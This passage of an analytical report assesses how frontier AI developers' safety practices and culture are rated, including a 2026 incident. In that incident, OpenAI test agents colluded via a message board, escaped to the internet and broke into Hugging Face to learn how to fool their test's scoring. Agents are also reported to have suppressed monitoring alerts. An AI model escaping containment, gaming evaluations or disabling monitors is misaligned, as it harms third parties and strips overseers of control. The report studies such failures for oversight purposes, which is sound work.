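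If three quarters of the accident plants and half of the others were rated reactive or lower, a study of 60 accident plants and 120 others would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should exclude famous cases such as Texas City, which the assessors might recognize, and documents that exist only because of an accident, since investigators tend to collect far more paper than ordinary auditors do. Paper records can't fully capture a culture, so a negative result might mean only that the assessors had too little to work with.

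Counting smaller events would allow a quicker test of whether ratings predict outcomes. In a refinery, these could be leaks, small fires and overfilled towers. For drilling rigs, the CSB suggests monitoring well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into the well. These events are more closely related to major accidents than a cut hand is, and some happen often enough to count.

Counting events that workers choose to report would have the same problem as injury rates, because a site where workers report openly would look more dangerous than one where they hide events. Where possible, researchers should count events from instrument records, such as pressure readings and relief valve openings, and check that the instruments work. At Texas City, for example, the control system wrongly recorded a level of 7.9 feet.

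## How AI developers' safety practice has been scored

Several organizations publish safety ratings of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These ratings name the companies, unlike the surveys behind maturity models for responsible AI. Raters rarely have inside access to a developer and work mainly from what it publishes, especially its safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Other ratings cover the models themselves. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

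### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- *risk assessment*: tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders before release
- *current harms*: benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use
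- *safety frameworks*: how the company's policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risks
- *existential safety*: plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- *governance and accountability*: company structure and whistleblowing
- *information sharing*: openness about models, risks, incidents and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0.

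| Company | Grade | Score | Some of the experts' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | It has the most detailed framework, but it withdrew a promise to pause development even if competitors don't. |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | It tests for the broadest range of risks, but its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Its framework now covers more risks, but it is unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes. |
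| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | It analyzes threats well, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | It is more open than other Chinese developers, but has no published framework. |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Its benchmark results were better than expected, but it has no published framework. |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | It has a framework, but there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team. |
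| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | It has no published framework and poor benchmark results. |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | It has no published framework, and its leaders play down severe risks. |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in the 2026 report because its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires, although one sentence of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. The drop is poor evidence that OpenAI became less safe, because between the two editions the institute added the indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. If four experts graded a domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one of them given it a B- instead of a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

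xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not complete the survey. The experts had other reasons to mark it down, including serious incidents involving its chatbot. But the institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company that discloses little from one that does little.

One of the 37 indicators, on reporting culture, is close to a dimension of a culture ladder. It concerns whether employees feel they can safely raise concerns. The experts had to judge this from leaders' behavior, outside evidence and past incidents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but its record was poor. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they had no reports of retaliation and disagreed about how to interpret this. A lack of reports could mean that employees speak up without trouble or that nobody dares to. The institute warns that its focus on documented practices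 "may undervalue" safety culture.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the French nonprofit SaferAI studied a narrower subject in more detail. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

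Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that covers it moderately well gets 50, and one that meets the highest possible standard gets 100. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". The overall score is a weighted average.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), the Emirati company G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

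Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company had met, and they think low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. AI companies could borrow governance practices such as risk committees and internal auditors from other industries, which have long had them.

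The ceiling is useful because it makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody could promise more. But it probably overstates what a leading developer could easily commit to. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and a company with less capable models can make a strict promise more easily. Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to pick ones that the raters set too high. If all twelve frameworks deserved 30 percent on a criterion and the raters' errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 46 percent.

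The percentages also make the ranking look more certain than it is. One or two researchers scored each framework first. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but no second team scored the frameworks separately. The researchers admit that the line between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp. Moving OpenAI from 25 to 50 percent on three criteria of average weight would add about 1.2 points to its total, probably enough to put it ahead of Anthropic.

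### A culture score from a few sentences

Three of the criteria are about risk culture: whether leaders set the right tone, whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. On the second criterion, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 percent, for writing about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers", interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and running regular safety drills.

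The researchers did not interview any of those engineers or watch a drill. NVIDIA may do everything it describes. But Cohere would presumably also score 75 percent if it copied the passage into its framework, even if nobody there changed how they worked.

A score can also fall when only the wording changes. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, while the next version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge, although the three councils may have kept meeting as before. The researchers acknowledge that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, and can't tell whether the company keeps it or whether the process behind it is any good.

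Hudson thought mission statements were nearly worthless as evidence of a company's stage. A promise in a safety framework is better evidence because it can be specific enough to check. For example, a promised drill would have a date and a list of participants. California law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

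The choice of documents can matter as much as their content. xAI scored 75 percent on speaking up because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework doesn't rule out retaliation. But the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI an F for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. The experts also considered company structure and past behavior, and OpenAI was one of only two companies that had published a full whistleblowing policy.

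### SaferAI's maturity labels

SaferAI also publishes its own ratings, with labels for the maturity of each company's risk management. It scored companies out of 5 in the first edition, in October 2024. TIME reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI came last with 0.

In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages based on the 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic got 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and no company did better than "weak". The twelve-framework study has nearly the same figures for these five, as expected, since the same organization used the same criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

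SaferAI changed its method between 2024 and 2025, so Anthropic's move from "moderate" to "weak" may not reflect worse practice. In 2024 SaferAI gave credit for anything a company had published, including research, and in 2025 it counted only the company's framework. A workplace that used both editions of the Energy Institute's workshop booklet could also have dropped a stage because the booklet had changed.

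The labels resemble the stages of a ladder, but each summarizes an average, so two "weak" companies may have very different strengths.

### Where the ratings agree and differ

A fourth rating, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), gives 27 percent of the weight to risk assessment, 21 percent to preventing models from scheming against their developers, and 14 percent to supporting safety research. The rest goes to preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security, sharing information about risks, and planning. No category covers how managers or staff behave.

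Five companies appear in all three of the ratings below. The number in brackets is each company's rank among the five.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4) |
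| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 3% (5) |

The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all ranked Anthropic first and xAI last. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent ratings would be, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. All three also read many of the same public documents, so they could all overrate a company that writes about safety better than it practices it.

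The ratings differ mostly because they count different things. Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI on AI Lab Watch, and about three quarters of that lead comes from its support for safety research. Stelling and colleagues give no credit for research. They put Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework explains in more detail how its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

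The ratings also cover different periods. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic replaced that version on February 24, 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and the index's experts took this change into account.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes of his percentages, "I don't feel great about the numbers", but he thinks they are better than any available substitute. He calls the scorecard mostly a collection of information. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists which elements each company's policy contains without scoring them.

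None of these raters observes three things that someone using a culture ladder would want to know:

| Subject | What the raters have | What they don't observe |
|---|---|---|
| How managers take bad news | Promises that test results will reach senior leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI each score 75% for these. | What the leaders did when a result threatened a launch date |
| What staff report | Whistleblowing policies and publicly known cases of retaliation | How many concerns staff raised, what they were about, and what happened next |
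| Who can stop work | Written decision procedures. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% for these. | Whether anyone has used the power to stop a launch, and whether someone overruled them |

OpenAI, for example, scored 90 percent for having a board committee that can reverse its leaders' decisions. The score does not depend on how many decisions, if any, the committee has reversed.

### The developers' objections

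Mistral, which came last in the index, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes companies like itself whose models anyone can download and modify. Its business customers decide how to deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also thinks it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

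The objection is partly valid, because one indicator covers preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the model on their own computers. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it had committed at the Seoul summit to publishing one. Alibaba Cloud also releases downloadable models and scored more than twice as high, although its grade was still only a D-.

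Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views could lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much. The effect is probably larger for companies that consider such risks remote, because existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score. Companies also earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could run careful tests and still oppose that policy.

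The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This gives a company a reason to make its promises depend on what others do. The raters in both the index and the framework study still have good grounds to give such promises less credit, because they leave outsiders less sure of what the company will do. Also, if every company sets its standards by its competitors', one company that lowers its standards can lead the rest to do the same.

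### The EU's measure on risk culture

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a culture ladder covers. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. One measure commits these developers to promoting a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for severe risks approach those risks in a reasoned and balanced way. METR (2025) includes a section on risk culture in a framework document linked to the Code, after sections on who is responsible for risks and what resources they get.

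The Code gives examples of what a healthy risk culture looks like. Leaders explain the framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives don't encourage excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company reminds staff of its whistleblowing policy every year and doesn't retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities.

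A regulator could check several of these without relying on the framework's wording. It could ask for the log of internal reports, choose twenty at random, trace what happened to each, and interview the people who made them. The number of reports alone would be ambiguous, as it is in hospitals and refineries. The regulator could also compare records of disputed launch decisions with what the company did.

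These are only examples, so a company could point to the easiest ones. A yearly email about the whistleblowing policy takes almost no effort and is weak evidence of a good safety culture.

Surveys would be more informative, but a company-wide average could hide the answers of the people who matter most. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 60 of whom test its models for dangerous capabilities. If only half of those 60 are comfortable raising concerns, but 97 percent of everyone else is, the company can truthfully report that 96 percent of its employees are comfortable doing so. The AI Office would need the results for each team, from a survey run by someone other than the developer.

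## Whether frontier AI developers can be placed on a culture ladder

No researcher, safety professional, former employee or regulator appears to have used a stated method to place a frontier AI developer, or the whole industry, at a named stage of a culture ladder. But several people have described a developer's culture in words that resemble the description of a stage. One incident in 2026 produced enough evidence about OpenAI to try placing it on a ladder.

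### Verdicts without a stage

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said OpenAI works by trial and error, "looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response". He thinks this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable.

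Part of that description fits the reactive stage, because the improvements follow the failures, but looking for problems fits the proactive stage. Robinson doesn't seem to have had a ladder in mind. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, so he knows things that nobody could learn from its published framework. But he is one person, and people who resign in protest may not be typical of the staff.

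State officials have been harsher. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Taken literally, that would put OpenAI near the pathological stage. But Marshall made the accusation while announcing a subpoena, before he had OpenAI's answers. The company also had some oversight, since its monitoring tools raised alerts before and after the incident he was investigating.

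### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off to show what they could do. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

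Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

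OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's account of what its staff knew and did:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the security test and advise that the test need not stop. |
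| July 4–7 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, close the gaps they find and resume testing. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by another route. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
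| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the break-in on July 20 and says so publicly the next day. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection.

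### Which stage the response fits

The descriptors for incident response on Hudson's ladder run from rewriting a procedure after an accident (reactive), through slow action and statistics (calculative), to a search for faults in the management system (proactive). OpenAI's conduct fits all three in places:

| Stage | Facts that fit |
|---|---|
| Reactive | In early July OpenAI closed the gaps the agents had used and restarted the tests, and the agents got out another way within about a day. It extended monitoring of the models' written reasoning to such tests only after the break-in. |
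| Calculative | OpenAI had a response plan, on-call staff and monitoring tools. They produced an alert on June 27, but the test went on. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what another team had seen in May. |
| Proactive | OpenAI looked for causes in its own safeguards and escalation rules. It paused some training, let outsiders study the agents' behavior and published lessons for other companies. |

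OpenAI probably fits the calculative stage best in the weeks before the break-in. Its systems picked up the trouble, but nobody put the signs together. In Westrum's terms, it resembles a bureaucratic organization more than a pathological one, since there is no evidence that anyone punished the team that saw the message board. But OpenAI doesn't say whom that team told, and the answer could change the rating.

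The decision on June 27 to let the test continue looks bad in hindsight. An assessor could judge it better if OpenAI had published how often its staff receive such alerts and how many turn out to be harmless. If 99 in 100 are harmless, a sensible person might have made the same decision. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then the staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

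Nearly all the evidence of proactive behavior dates from after the break-in, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful. State attorneys general were asking questions, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes. Even a reactive company improves its safeguards after an accident, so the test of a proactive one could be whether it also fixes problems that haven't yet caused an accident.

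Some of the changes go further than closing the same gap again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June 27, when the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay.

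The company is less convincing when it says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. It had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident may not show that it would catch a different one.

The causes OpenAI names are also evidence of where it sits on the ladder. On the lower stages, managers blame the worker. Here the agents are in the worker's position, and a reactive company might conclude that they misbehaved and need more training. OpenAI does plan to retrain its models, but it also names impossible tasks, missing safeguards and weak escalation. Still, its plan for changing how staff respond to incidents takes up only about two of the technical report's 37 pages, and OpenAI says it hasn't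 finished reviewing its own processes.

### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack predictable and attributes it to a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and obstructed his investigation.

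These are allegations that Bonta's office made to win a case. If a court finds them true, the calculative rating would be too generous, because a company that ignores its own policies has calculative systems only on paper. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

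The dispute over numbers matters most for a culture rating. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in late July that it found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents.

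OpenAI may have held back bad news, which would point to a low stage. Or it may have found most of the incidents later, when it searched the records of millions of past runs, and searching that hard for its own failures is proactive. The dates on which staff first logged each incident would do much to show which explanation is right, but outsiders don't have them.

In October, OpenAI also voluntarily reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta cites that admission against the company. Whatever the court decides about the problem, an assessor should give some credit for the disclosure, since companies will otherwise learn to withhold such findings.

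### Other developers

Agents have escaped at other developers too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says Anthropic reported similar incidents, and METR itself documented dozens more across all major AI companies. OpenAI is therefore the easiest to rate mainly because its incident was public and well documented, and its culture is not necessarily worse.

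For the other developers, there is only fragmentary evidence. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. A critic could call that reversion, since the company gave up a safeguard under competitive pressure. A defender could say that Anthropic replaced a promise it no longer expected to keep with one it could keep. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in without waiting for competitors to do the same, which shows how loosely promises and actions can be connected. To judge Anthropic's culture, an assessor would need to know how the company decided to drop its commitment and whether it listened to staff who objected.

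In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic had publicly criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety testing. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a report, and the absence of one suggests that xAI lacked even the paperwork of a calculative company at the time. But both critics worked for competitors and could not see how xAI's own staff discussed the release.

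Whistleblowing policies are just as hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy. It did so only after journalists revealed that it had restricted what former employees could say about it. Judged by the policy alone, OpenAI would rate above its competitors on speaking up, but the history makes the policy look reactive. Neither the policy nor its history shows whether an engineer there feels safe reporting a problem today. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Depending on the facts, the dismissals could be ordinary discipline or a warning to other staff.

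### The case for placing them

A culture ladder can in principle be applied to AI developers, because they too are organizations in which people notice problems, decide whether to mention them and face deadlines. The failure to connect the May observation with the July incident would be familiar to a refinery investigator.

The larger developers also have much of what defines the calculative stage, including written frameworks, response plans, safety committees and incident reports. US states increasingly require these. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York will require frameworks too, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm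 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

This fits Hudson's view that regulation can push companies up the lower stages. It also makes a "calculative" rating less informative. Once the law requires every large developer to have a framework, having one shows only that the company obeys the law, as with British offshore operators after Piper Alpha. A rating would have to depend on how developers use their frameworks.

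A rough placement could still be useful. Telling OpenAI that its monitoring worked but its teams did not share what they saw is more helpful than giving it a C. But that advice comes from the ladder's descriptors, so the company could act on it without being assigned a stage.

### The case against

Most culture ladders come from workplaces where accidents happen on site. An AI developer's main hazard is a product that other people use, so its staff can be careful at work and still release a model that helps a stranger commit a crime. This objection is strong for released models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. It is weaker for the July incident, which started in a test environment that the developer's own staff controlled.

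Developers also have no equivalent of the recordable injury rate, poor as that measure is. OpenAI's 80 incidents can't serve as one without a common definition of "loss of control" and a count of how many agents the company ran. Differences in detection would also distort any comparison. Suppose two developers run the same number of agents. The first has 50 loss-of-control incidents and notices 40, while the second has 200 and notices 20. The second would report half as many incidents despite having four times as many.

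Placing a company at a single stage would also hide differences between its parts. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents and protected its public products with safeguards it did not use in the security tests. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An assessor who visited the product teams in June might have been impressed. BP and Transocean had the same problem before the Macondo blowout: their systems were better on paper than at the well.

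Developers also change quickly. In two months, OpenAI went from letting a suspicious test continue to expecting staff to pause one whenever they couldn't clear a severe alert. The five years that Canada allows between assessments of its nuclear plants would be far too long. Ratings based on attitudes could also go out of date quickly, even if attitudes change more slowly than rules. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. When most of the staff are that new, the culture may be less stable than at a refinery where people stay for decades.

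The most practical objection to placing developers on a ladder is that outsiders mostly see documents. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on June 3. About a week earlier, a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the institute's experts could not have known this when they ranked OpenAI second of nine companies.

### Access that would make a rating credible

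The outside investigation of the July incident went further than most. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

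But the investigators' seven questions covered the models and the test, not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They could study the reasoning of more than a thousand AI agents, but it was not their job to find out why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. A conversation about that decision would be more useful for a culture rating than most of the agents' transcripts.

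Confidential interviews with staff would be the best place to start. Assessors should choose whom to interview and include former employees. They could ask the team that saw the message board in May whom it told, and what it thought would happen if it asked for the tests to stop. Assessors should keep answers from on-call engineers, researchers and product managers separate, because differences between these groups are part of the finding.

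Assessors would also need the complete incident log, with the date of each entry and any later changes. METR wants companies to keep such logs systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Because there are only about 80 incidents, assessors should read them all. If staff had ignored four of the 80, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 31 percent of the time.

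Records of delayed launches and stopped runs would show how developers act when safety costs money. OpenAI says it will keep its largest training run on hold until it has more evidence that its models and safeguards can be trusted. Assessors could ask it to write down in advance what evidence would be enough, then check whether the run resumed when that evidence arrived or when a competitor released a better model.

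The company being assessed should not control the final text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes. Assessors could agree to protect trade secrets without letting the company decide which findings to publish. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced that four outside evaluators will monitor its systems during testing before release. That may make the tests safer, but monitoring models is different from finding out whether staff feel able to stop a test.

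Finally, assessors would have to return, perhaps every six months. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits repeat visits because it leaves a record. On each visit, assessors could count the severe alerts that staff failed to clear in time and check how many led to a pause. If staff paused the activity after nine in ten such alerts in the first six months and after three in ten a year later, the company would be slipping back, even if the wording of the rule had not changed.
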